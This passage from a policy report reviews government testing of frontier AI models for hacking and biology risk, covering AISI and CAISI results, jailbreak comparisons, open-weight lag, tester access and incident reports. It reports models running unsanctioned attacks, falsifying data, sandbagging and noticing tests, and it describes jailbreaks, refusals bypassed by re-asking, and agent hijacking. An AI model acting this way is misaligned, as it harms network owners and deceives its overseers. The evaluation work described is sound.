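| OpenAI | Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 replayed tasks | 34 flags | 73 flags |
| AISI | Runs with unsanctioned attacks, internet rules unstated | 60 of 499 | Lower rate |
| AISI | Samples in which the model controlled its reasoning as told | 93% | 48% |
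| Irregular | Challenges solved on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Apollo Research | Runs with falsified data | 17 of 10,000 | 36 of 100 |

OpenAI published AISI's finding from the 60 runs in its own system card on the day of release. Six days later it revised the card to explain how its off-limits test related to the model's training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. AISI contributed by trying a situation that OpenAI had not reported trying. After an embarrassing incident, a company will naturally train its model to avoid a repeat and then test for a repeat, while an outsider is more likely to test for failures that have not happened yet.

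### Comparing rival companies

Each developer writes its own tests and chooses its own pass marks, so officials cannot rank companies by reading their reports. Even how a company counts refusals can change the result. On OpenAI's test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. Counting each refusal as correct raised its score to 90%. A rival model with the same knowledge and fewer refusals would have a quite different raw score.

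AISI's trends report from December 2025 is more useful for comparisons because the institute set common tasks for models from many companies. By then, every frontier model AISI tested was better than human experts at working out why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong. The best models scored about 83%, compared with 44% for the experts. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts at diagnosing these problems from photographs, for example of bacterial colonies in a dish. Models still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

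In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This may not mean that heavier use helped, since more determined novices may both ask more questions and do better work. The finding that every frontier model can give expert laboratory advice has clearer consequences for policy. A minister cannot deal with just one company, because strict safeguards there will send a determined user to another.

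More recent results suggest that ability in biology is rising less evenly than ability in hacking. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before its release. Astra scored 57.8% on a virology test, the highest SecureBio had seen. It scored about the same as Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and worse on a third test (61.6% against 67.6%). Scores on OpenAI's four current tests of advanced biological design were all below the company's provisional thresholds for its Critical rating. These results cover only one company's models, so a government would need to run the same tests on other companies' models to know whether progress has slowed across the industry.

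A single developer would have found AISI's comparison of safeguards the hardest part of the trends report to produce. A company can try to jailbreak a competitor's public product, but it has little reason to help fix the problem, and the competitor has little reason to give it special access. AISI worked with several of the leading companies and found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of malicious request, in every system it tested. Of the two models that differed 40-fold, an expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the weaker, using a weakness that was already public. The stronger took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily, and AISI often found it much easier to get other kinds of request past the safeguards.

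AISI also found that more capable models were barely better at resisting attacks. Across the models in a public attack competition, capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each developer puts into its defences. Ministers therefore cannot assume that safeguards will improve by themselves as models become more capable.

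The trends report names no models or companies, so a hospital choosing between two products cannot use it to find the safer one. It is also out of date, covering only models released up to October 2025. Four private red-teaming organisations tested Astra in 2026 and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Those criteria are stricter than a refusal test because they also consider whether the jailbroken model can still do useful work. OpenAI's automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has added mitigations. It would be valuable for AISI to repeat its comparison on the 2026 models, ideally with the same measure of expert hours, because the developers' own figures do not show whether the weakest company has caught up.

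### How far behind are open-weight models?

A developer that gives its model away wants it to look almost as good as the best closed models, while a developer that sells access wants the gap to look wide. Governments need a fair estimate of the gap to judge roughly how long defenders have before anyone can download today's best hacking abilities without safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from the six to ten months AISI measured in 2025. AISI estimates the lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. On 70 separate hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network,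 GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI gives the second result less weight because its tests include few simulated networks and many separate tasks.

The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, though this only helps against targets that DeepSeek can beat at least occasionally. Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek sometimes refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again.

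This lag describes past models, and AISI says it doesn't show that an open model will match Claude Mythos Preview within seven months of that model's jump in April. But the next Chinese model soon gave some evidence. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment on 23 July. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so an open-weight developer had matched Mythos Preview's first complete attack in a little over three months, although not its reliability.

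One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so it is weak evidence of how often Kimi K3 would succeed. The two institutes found a clearer gap in exploit writing. They tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choice, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes called their results preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

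A warning about an open-weight model is most useful before anyone can download it, and officials had this assessment four days before the planned release. Four days is probably too little time to negotiate with a foreign company, but it is enough to warn people who run small, poorly defended networks.

GLM-5.2 is the clearest case of a government reporting what a developer had not. Its maker, Z.ai, published no results on hacking ability, on safeguards, or on whether outsiders could hijack the model when it works as an agent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers all three. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that came without a malicious explanation. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded,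 but attacks that CAISI's automated system developed for the model were more successful.

CAISI also checked a claim that Z.ai did make, that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a private set CAISI wrote, they scored 42% and 61%, and GLM-5.2 was well behind even the older Opus 4.6. Developers may have trained on public problems, deliberately or not, but cannot have trained on ones they have never seen. A private test is therefore one of the most useful things a government can own, as long as it keeps the questions secret.

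CAISI has an interest in the answer too, since the politicians it answers to would like America to be ahead. But it reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking as readily as the model's weaknesses, and said it was probably the best open-weight model at its release. AISI, using its own set of hacking tasks, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6. National bias is a less likely explanation for the result because two governments reached it with different tests.

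### What companies let testers see

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without needing Z.ai's permission, as anyone can with an open-weight model. But open-weight models are some months behind the most capable ones, which are still closed. Developers of closed models decide what testers see and for how long, so governments must ask for access to the models that matter most.

The quality of access can also vary a great deal. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer filters off, but the models' refusal training was still active. SecureBio had fuller access to Astra, because OpenAI gave it a version trained to be helpful without the usual limits on biology. AISI could read Astra's full reasoning, so it knew the model had thought about permission before attacking. Apollo had no such access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness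 of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5.

Testers rarely get some kinds of access. AISI said in its trends report that it often could not fine-tune (further train) the models it tested. Without fine-tuning, testers cannot use the method that has worked best against sandbagging. Testing time is also limited. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them.

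These limits make a voluntary agreement hard to judge from outside. A company can truthfully announce that a government institute tested its model before release, even if the institute had three days, the filters were on and half the planned tests never ran. Readers of a safety report should look for the length of the test, the version tested and what the testers could not do. To its credit, OpenAI includes much of this for Astra in its card.

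### Seventeen days without early access

British access looked fragile after 24 September 2026, when the White House's request that AISI wait for American reviews became public. British testers had gone 17 days without early access by the time the White House dropped the request in October.

Seventeen days is longer than many of the tests take. AISI's runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range in November took four days. If AISI had received the original Astra 17 days later than it did, it would probably have missed the release, and the public would have seen OpenAI's claim of 0% without AISI's 12%.

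The same weeks also offer some evidence on a common worry about voluntary testing, that an institute will go easy on a company whose consent it needs. AISI published its report on Astra's simulated attacks on 28 September, four days after the request became public, when it had good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The report contradicted one of the main selling points of OpenAI's newest model, but OpenAI still gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This is only one case, and nobody outside can know which findings an institute has softened or never pursued.

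### Would a legal right to test help?

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's documents do not settle whether the company complies with the law, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

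However, the AI Office would struggle to use this power on an unreleased model, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. European officials could have demanded access to Astra after 3 September, but would have had a weak legal case for seeing it in August, when OpenAI was still deciding how to release it.

Britain and the United States have no equivalent. Amodei's plan to put evaluators inside each company would go furthest. The table compares these legal routes with the existing voluntary ones and with downloading an open-weight model.

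| Route | Can the developer refuse? | When testers see the model | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with AISI and CAISI | Yes | Often before release | Whatever the company agrees to |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Whatever the company agrees to |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Only at the risk of a fine | Mainly after release | An interface, source code or other technical means |
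| Amodei's plan | No | From training onwards | "Roughly employee-like access" |
| Downloading an open-weight model | No | After release | The full parameters |

Amodei's plan would have filled most of the gaps in the outside testing of Astra. Evaluators with an employee's access could have examined how OpenAI's training related to its off-limits test, and would not have had to finish in three days. They could also have watched the model while only OpenAI's staff were using it. That period matters more as models improve, because a model that attacks systems without permission can do so from inside the company that built it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to secure its systems.

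The main argument against compelling companies to give testers access is that some testers now get more than a law might require. By agreement, OpenAI turned off filters, shared full reasoning and supplied a version with fewer limits. Under a legal duty, its lawyers might advise it to hand over the minimum, and companies would probably be less candid with a regulator that can block their products. A badly written law could therefore entitle testers to examine every model while leaving them with less information about each.

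Lawmakers can reduce this risk by specifying the access in detail. At a minimum, testers need the version the company intends to release, a version with the safeguards off, the model's full reasoning, the ability to fine-tune the model, and enough time to finish. A right to "access" without these would have given AISI some access in September, but not enough to complete the tests of Astra that it had to leave unfinished.

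## What cyber exercises, field trials and incident reports add

Governments need cyber exercises, trials on their own systems and reports of real attacks to learn how quickly a water company would notice an attack, or which tools criminals have started to use. Testing a model cannot show them this, even if the tester has an employee's access to it. Governments have learned little about AI capability from most exercises, because the organisers set out to practise procedures. Britain's trial of frontier models on government code and the NCSC's reports from autumn 2026 are more informative, but neither includes the figures needed to estimate harm from a cyber range score.

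### Exercises that practise procedures

In June 2024 more than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The script described an attack on a system that used AI, not an attack by AI. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), participants thought such an attack would need a different playbook from a typical hack.

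CISA then held a second exercise, in which AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook for handling AI incidents jointly. It published the playbook in January 2025. The objectives listed in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* all concern information sharing and response plans, and neither exercise measured what a model could do.

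More recent tabletop exercises have put AI on the attacking side. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes a half-day exercise in April with 14 executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the scenario, an enemy in a future Indo-Pacific crisis used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July exercise in which members of Congress had to choose responses to Chinese attacks on American infrastructure.

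In a tabletop exercise, the scriptwriters decide what the AI can do. If they give the attacker a model that takes over a network in an hour, the players learn how they would cope, but not whether any model could do it. Scriptwriters can use results from cyber ranges to set a realistic pace. In a script based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, an attacker who gained a foothold at 6 pm on Friday would control the most sensitive systems by 9:30 the next morning. The players would then have to say which staff were on duty overnight.

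The Army also wanted to find existing AI tools that could help its defenders, and was asking vendors about them. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, came away with 19 points for improvement. None was a specific product, and the Army's account does not list them.

The table shows how large the main exercises were and what part AI played.

| Exercise | Date | Participants | Part played by AI |
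|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Storm IX (US) | April 2024 | More than 2,200 people | Not among the eight main findings |
| CISA's first AI tabletop | June 2024 | More than 50 AI experts | Target of the attack |
| Locked Shields (NATO centre) | April 2026 | More than 4,000 people from 41 countries | Language models helped both sides |
| US Army AI tabletop | April 2026 | 14 executives, with military leaders | Attacker in the script |
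| Cyber Europe (EU) | June 2026 | More than 5,000 people | None in the published scenario |
| Crossed Swords (NATO centre) | November 2026 | NATO operators | Agents in training for offensive operations |

Cyber Storm is the US national cyber exercise, held every two years. In the 2024 edition, attackers exploited badly configured cloud services, mainly in the food industry. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) found that participants did not understand the federal arrangements for coordinating a response to a major incident. Many were also surprised by how little a cloud provider can see of its customers' data during an attack. The exercise was not about AI, but these findings matter for AI policy because a company that needs a day to work out which agency to call and what its cloud provider can tell it will be too late to stop an attacker that needs 15 hours.

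HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* lists AI risks among the new challenges behind the next Cyber Storm exercise, planned for autumn 2026 with 2,000 participants. Organisers simulate the whole incident without touching live systems. CISA took about five months to report on the 2024 exercise, so officials may wait until spring 2027 for the lessons.

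Europe's exercise in June 2026 was also about coordination. In the scenario, cyberattacks halted cargo in ports and stopped trains at borders. The exercise was the first EU-wide test of a 2025 plan that sets out who does what in a cyber crisis, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). In *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026), ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, promises after-action reports but describes no AI attacker or defender.

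### Exercises with live attackers

NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, the CCDCOE, runs exercises that come much closer to testing AI against people. In Locked Shields, teams defend simulated national systems against human attackers while keeping services running, writing reports for their leaders and answering the media. The 2026 edition had 16 teams and about 8,000 attacks over two days, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). A year earlier, AI had featured mainly as "AI-driven narratives" in the scenario, which CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) lists among the new features.

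*Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that, after the 2026 exercise, a representative of the centre called language models a "massive force multiplier" for both sides. This is the judgement of people who watched AI in a contest with real defenders, but it came without figures. It also leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more, which is what governments most need to know.

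Some defenders have tried AI agents in these exercises. Mauno Pihelgas, writing on the blog of the software company Dynatrace, describes a rehearsal in March 2026 in which 16 teams faced about 6,000 attacks. A research team that included the Dutch and Swiss defence establishments has used the exercises to explore whether agents can sort alerts, add context to them and pick out the incidents most likely to interrupt a service. In one experiment, the same flaw affected several machines, and the agent on each machine found it separately, at different times. Had the agents shared what they knew, the later ones could have found it sooner. A test of a single agent would not have shown this. Dynatrace sells monitoring software, so it has a reason to be enthusiastic, and the post gives no detection rates.

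The CCDCOE could measure the effect of AI on defence without building anything new. It could give AI agents to eight of the 16 Locked Shields teams, chosen at random, and compare the scores. With only 16 teams, the average difference would have to be about 1.5 times the standard deviation of team scores for the organisers to have an 80% chance of detecting it (at the usual 5% significance level). Including 16 more teams from the rehearsal would reduce that to about one standard deviation. Countries enter partly to compete, though, so those without agents might object.

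Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, reports that AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak were added to the centre's offensive exercise, Crossed Swords, in November 2026. The exercise combines cyber and physical operations. NATO operators built and deployed agents themselves with OpenAI's help, according to Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*. An exercise like this can show how much a model helps trained attackers, which AISI did not measure on Zero Energy. To measure this, the organisers would have to run some teams without the agents and record how far each team got. OpenAI would also have to accept that the results might reflect badly on its models.

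### Automated defence in a competition

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. The rules banned human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted flaws.

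DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. At the semi-final a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. Some early reports of the final give lower percentages because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70. The 68% is a share of all the planted flaws, although DARPA's corrected text describes it as a share of those the systems found. They patched 80% of the flaws they found (43 ÷ 54).

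The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six in C code and 12 in Java. The software's maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six. The systems did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws, but CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the real flaws in Java and none in C. Six is a small number, but a government that had looked only at the planted flaws would have expected several successful patches in C.

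DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the average cost at about $152 per task. This is the cost of one success, and a proof that a flaw exists and a patch each count as a success, so it is not the cost of both finding and fixing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, only $82,000 of it on language models and the rest on computing. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, planted and real. The total paid for seven systems to search the same code. One team working alone would have spent about $51,000 on average and found fewer flaws.

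The competition was a fairer test of defence than a capture-the-flag task, because the systems had to repair software as well as break it. But it covered the part of defence that is easiest to mark, since the organisers knew where they had planted flaws and could score each patch automatically. Chismon's objection that defence often has no clear success state applies more to later work, such as installing a patch on a hospital's servers without interrupting care.

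### Britain's trial on its own code

In June 2026 the British government tested frontier models on code that its departments use. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a joint body of the NCSC and the science ministry, ran weekly hackathons with nine government organisations and specialists from AISI. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* explains that the trial was needed because a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean that a model can find and fix real flaws.

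The teams searched code that departments had already published, so it was easy to share with the companies that run the models. Each team built its own tools. One team passed every collection of code through six AI agents in turn, with each agent challenging the previous one's conclusions. One agent, for example, downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. People then checked every result. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then had models treat the output as leads, combine separate weaknesses into possible attack paths and check whether those paths would work.

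After a month the participants had 407 findings. Some were critical, such as weaknesses that would have let an outsider skip a login or run commands on a government machine. Departments already knew about some of the findings and had other protections in place. They fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

One finding was a flaw in the software behind an important digital service. Outsiders could comment on proposed changes to the code, and a specially written comment could start an automated job that ran commands hidden in the text. The usual protection against unknown contributors did not apply, because the job was started by a comment rather than a code change. An attacker could have stolen passwords and access tokens, then used them to tamper with the service's code. To find this flaw, a model has to follow text from a comment box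 through several pieces of software. The centre reports that models could trace flaws from one service to another, which traditional scanners cannot do.

The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 for each of the 407 findings. That excludes staff time, which probably cost more. If each finding took two hours to check and specialists cost £50 an hour, checking them all would have cost about £41,000, three times as much as the tokens. The centre found that agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and that badly directed runs wasted tokens on unimportant code. Departments still had to put each repair through their normal process.

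The trial is good evidence that frontier models can find serious flaws in real government software at a low price, but much weaker evidence of how good they are at finding them. The centre does not say how many of the 407 findings were critical, how many false alarms people threw out or how many flaws the models missed. The trial also had no comparison group, and nine teams of specialists searching the same code for a month without AI would have found something too. The centre plans to add departments, models and unpublished code in a second phase. It could give half of the code to teams without frontier models and compare the results.

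The centre also concluded that which model the teams used mattered less than how they used it, and that many models somewhat behind the frontier scanned code about as well as those at it. This fits Booz Allen's experience with its cheap scaffold. But it may be true only of scanning, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, released within months of each other, performed very differently on Zero Energy. For scanning at least, defenders need not wait for access to the newest model, and keeping that model from attackers will not stop them from finding ordinary flaws.

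The NCSC's annual report describes a similar effort called Project DROMOS, which began as a four-week pilot and may overlap with the hackathons. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government extended the project to live systems and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. Tests on live systems can reveal weaknesses that do not appear in the code, such as an outdated server.

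### What attackers do with AI

In late September 2026, attacks had still not increased to match the large number of new software patches. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors were reporting attackers who used agentic frameworks, which are scaffolds that let a model carry out much of an attack by itself. These frameworks were intended for security testers. Attackers reportedly used the most prominent one, Artex, to break into the European Commission's systems in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use Artex (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

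The NCSC added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The frameworks also used tools that a typical attacker could already get. AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. A human attacker might try a few likely ways into a company and move on, while an agent can check every one, and may find in minutes a password left in a public file years ago. Martin reported in September that even the models that reached real systems during companies' own security tests over the summer mostly got in by basic means, such as exposed login details.

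This seems to conflict with Zero Energy, where the Astra models found their way through a network in which nobody had planted a weakness. One explanation is that attackers do not need that ability yet, because they can get in through flaws for which organisations have not installed the available patch. The NCSC's annual report notes that even state-linked groups often exploit such flaws.

Attackers also mostly use weaker models. The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks to the frameworks and to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models. AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, so if that lag holds, by some point between January and April 2027 anyone will be able to download a model about as capable at hacking. The absence of novel attacks in November 2026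 is therefore weak evidence about what attackers will do in mid-2027.

A third possibility is that the NCSC doesn't see the best attacks. It learns about an incident only if someone notices it, and a model that quietly exploits an unknown flaw is less likely to be noticed than one that tries every password it can find. This might account for some of the difference, but there is no evidence of a large number of hidden attacks.

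The incident reports do help show how noisy AI attackers are, which AISI's ranges left open. The NCSC found the current frameworks noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that future ones might be stealthier. Monitoring therefore looks worthwhile against the attackers of late 2026, and AISI's results from undefended ranges probably overstate what these frameworks would achieve against a company with a good security team.

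It is also unclear how many of the AI-assisted attacks would have happened without AI. Suppose a country has 1,000 serious attacks a month, and the number involving AI rises from 50 to 200 in half a year while the total stays the same. AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled, but there are no more victims than before, because existing criminals have only changed their tools. The NCSC gave no totals in November, so readers cannot tell whether attacks rose overall. Some of the rise in AI-assisted attacks may also come from better detection, because noisy tools are easy to recognise and incident teams had begun to look for them.

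The share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit is another possible check on the range results. The number of recorded vulnerabilities has risen very fast. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand in a single month. In early November experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation, which would mean that the exploited share was falling.

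A fall in the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit can mislead ministers. If researchers record 40,000 flaws in one year and attackers exploit 800, the share is 2%. If AI helps researchers find 80,000 the next year and attackers still exploit 800, the share falls to 1%, although nobody is any safer. Attackers might never have found or wanted the extra flaws. The share also counts a flaw that attackers used once the same as one they used against 10,000 companies. Ministers would learn more from the number of organisations attacked through each flaw and how long those organisations had gone without installing the patch.

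### From test scores to harm

A simple formula shows what is missing between a range score and an estimate of harm:

successful attacks = N × p × r

The number of successful attacks made with a model is the number of attempts, times the model's success rate on a cyber range, times the ratio of its success rate on real networks to its rate on the range. Governments have estimates of the range success rate, but they have only a vague idea of the number of attempts and almost no idea of the ratio. With 1,000 attempts a month and a 60% success rate on the range, there would be 30 successful attacks a month if the ratio were 0.05 and 300 if it were 0.5. Even if AISI measured the range success rate perfectly, it would not know which of these to expect.

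The best way to estimate r is to let models attack real organisations that have agreed to it. Two of CISA's exercises with human red teams had very different results (Geller, 2026, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*). Because organisations vary so much, a government would need to test many of them. If a model broke into four of 20 volunteer organisations, the 95% interval for its success rate on similar networks would be 6% to 44%. Volunteers probably have better security than most organisations, so the true rate for the whole country might be higher. A model attacking a live network can also do damage, so human supervisors would have to be able to stop it at once.

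Governments could also test the tools that attackers used in real incidents. AISI could run Artex on The Last Ones, with the same open-weight model that attackers used, and see how far it gets. If it rarely finishes the range but regularly breaks into real companies, the range is harder than the networks attackers choose. If it does well on the range but usually fails against real companies, defenders are probably stopping it.

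To estimate how many attacks are attempted, agencies need to hear about failures as well as successes. Fifty reported break-ins could be the result of 60 attempts or of 60,000, and the two would call for very different policies. Developers of closed models can count suspicious requests in their own logs, but nobody has such logs for a model that runs on a criminal's computer. Agencies could set up decoy servers to count some of those attempts. They could also ask every victim which framework the attacker used, how it got in, how long that took, and when somebody noticed.

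All this evidence would describe models that attackers already have, while ministers mostly want to know about the next one. An estimate of r from older models is useful for a new model only if r stays roughly the same as models improve. It may not, because a stronger model might be better at hiding from defenders, and that skill would not raise its score on a range that has no defenders. Governments would therefore have to repeat the live trials with each large jump in capability, and could stop only once r had stayed roughly the same over several generations of models.

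## Publishing test results or keeping them secret

A hospital can prepare for a new model's hacking ability only if somebody tells it about it, but attackers can read the same announcement. By late 2026, AISI in Britain was still publishing detailed results for named American models, while CAISI in the United States had stopped publishing. There are good reasons to hide test questions and working attacks, much weaker reasons to hide the scores of released models, and even weaker reasons to hide the rules of a testing programme.

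### What officials can hide

Secrecy about a test can cover five things, and different people gain and lose from each.

| What officials hide | Who gains from secrecy | Who loses from secrecy | What attackers would learn from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers | Defenders and the public, who get more reliable scores | Researchers and developers, who cannot spot faulty questions; allies, who must write their own | Sometimes a working attack |
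| Methods | Defenders, if a method would work as an attack tool | Researchers, allies, and developers who want to contest a result | Better ways to run a model |
| Scores | Developers with embarrassing results | Defenders, allies, researchers and the public | Which model to try first |
| An unreleased model's existence | Its developer | Allies and defenders who need time to prepare | That there is something worth stealing |
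| Advice to ministers | Officials, who can be frank | The public, who cannot tell whether ministers followed it | Which weaknesses worry the government |

Test tasks have the strongest case for secrecy, because a private test like the one that showed GLM-5.2's weaker coding loses its value once developers can train on it. Replacing a leaked test can also be slow, given that AISI spent five months working on Zero Energy. But testers can describe a task without giving it away. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI said that its private test of cyber safeguards has 30 requests, each with an openly malicious purpose, and listed the kinds of activity they cover. It described its biology questions in only two sentences, which is reasonable because a list of the most worrying questions could help someone cause harm.

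Hiding methods does more harm to researchers. CAISI reported that maths scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt supplied by Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer. Anyone who didn't know about the prompt and got lower scores could have wrongly accused Z.ai of exaggerating. Token budgets, scaffolds and safeguard settings also affect scores so much that a score is hard to use unless they are published with it. There is more reason to keep transcripts of successful attacks secret, since they may contain exploits that still work.

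Once a model is on sale, hiding its scores protects very little. Criminals have a strong incentive to find out what the model does, and they can do so by trying it. A small hospital has no staff to test it, so it depends on the published result. Comparisons of safeguards are an exception. AISI was probably right not to name the model that an expert jailbroke in ten minutes, because that would have sent malicious users straight to it. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, customers have a good claim to know which model it was.

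Developers want to hide unreleased models from competitors and investors, and governments want to hide them from thieves. Both reasons for secrecy mostly end when the model is released. OpenAI, for example, published AISI's finding of simulated supply-chain attacks on the day it released GPT-6 Astra. Allied governments are in a harder position because they need to know about a model before its release, as the 17-day dispute over British access showed.

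Advice to ministers needs some protection, since officials will write more cautiously if they expect it to be published. Governments and legislatures can still publish their conclusions without the secrets behind them. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published five findings on Chinese models, with recommendations, and put sensitive material in a classified annex. Readers can compare the recommendations with what Congress does, although they cannot check the annex.

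### What the June order made secret

Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a "classified benchmarking process". According to the text in the Federal Register, the process covers "advanced cyber capabilities", so the order did not classify tests of biological or chemical risk. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not mention CAISI or instruct anyone to stop publishing.

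Under the order, developers choose whether to give the government early access. They can also ask whether a model counts as covered and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it next. In practice, companies may have had less choice. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government was dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House still called participation voluntary, which outsiders cannot easily check because it has not published the terms.

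The order does not require those terms to be secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmarking but not the voluntary framework. A White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Many unclassified government documents are not broadcast, but rules differ because people need to read them to follow them.

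Leaks revealed part of the framework. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and that it excludes open models. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they would release. An attacker probably couldn't use most of this. The exact storage arrangements might help a thief, but officials could leave those out and publish the rest.

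Smaller developers have more to lose from a secret framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies not invited to the White House's August meeting could have to decide whether to opt in without a briefing. Suppose a start-up plans to launch in March and does not know whether its model is covered. If it waits 30 days for a review it did not need, it loses a month of sales, and if it launches without one, it may anger the agencies it hopes to sell to. Its larger competitors can plan around the rules because they have read them. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two senators have asked about industry influence on the framework. The public cannot judge that influence without seeing the framework.

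The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that the phrase "as appropriate" could leave even participating developers with limited insight into how the government evaluated their models. The order sets no deadline for a response, and a developer has few ways to contest a decision based on a classified record. If the benchmark gave a model credit for an attack that only worked because of a faulty test server, only the developer might be able to notice the error, and it might never see the transcript.

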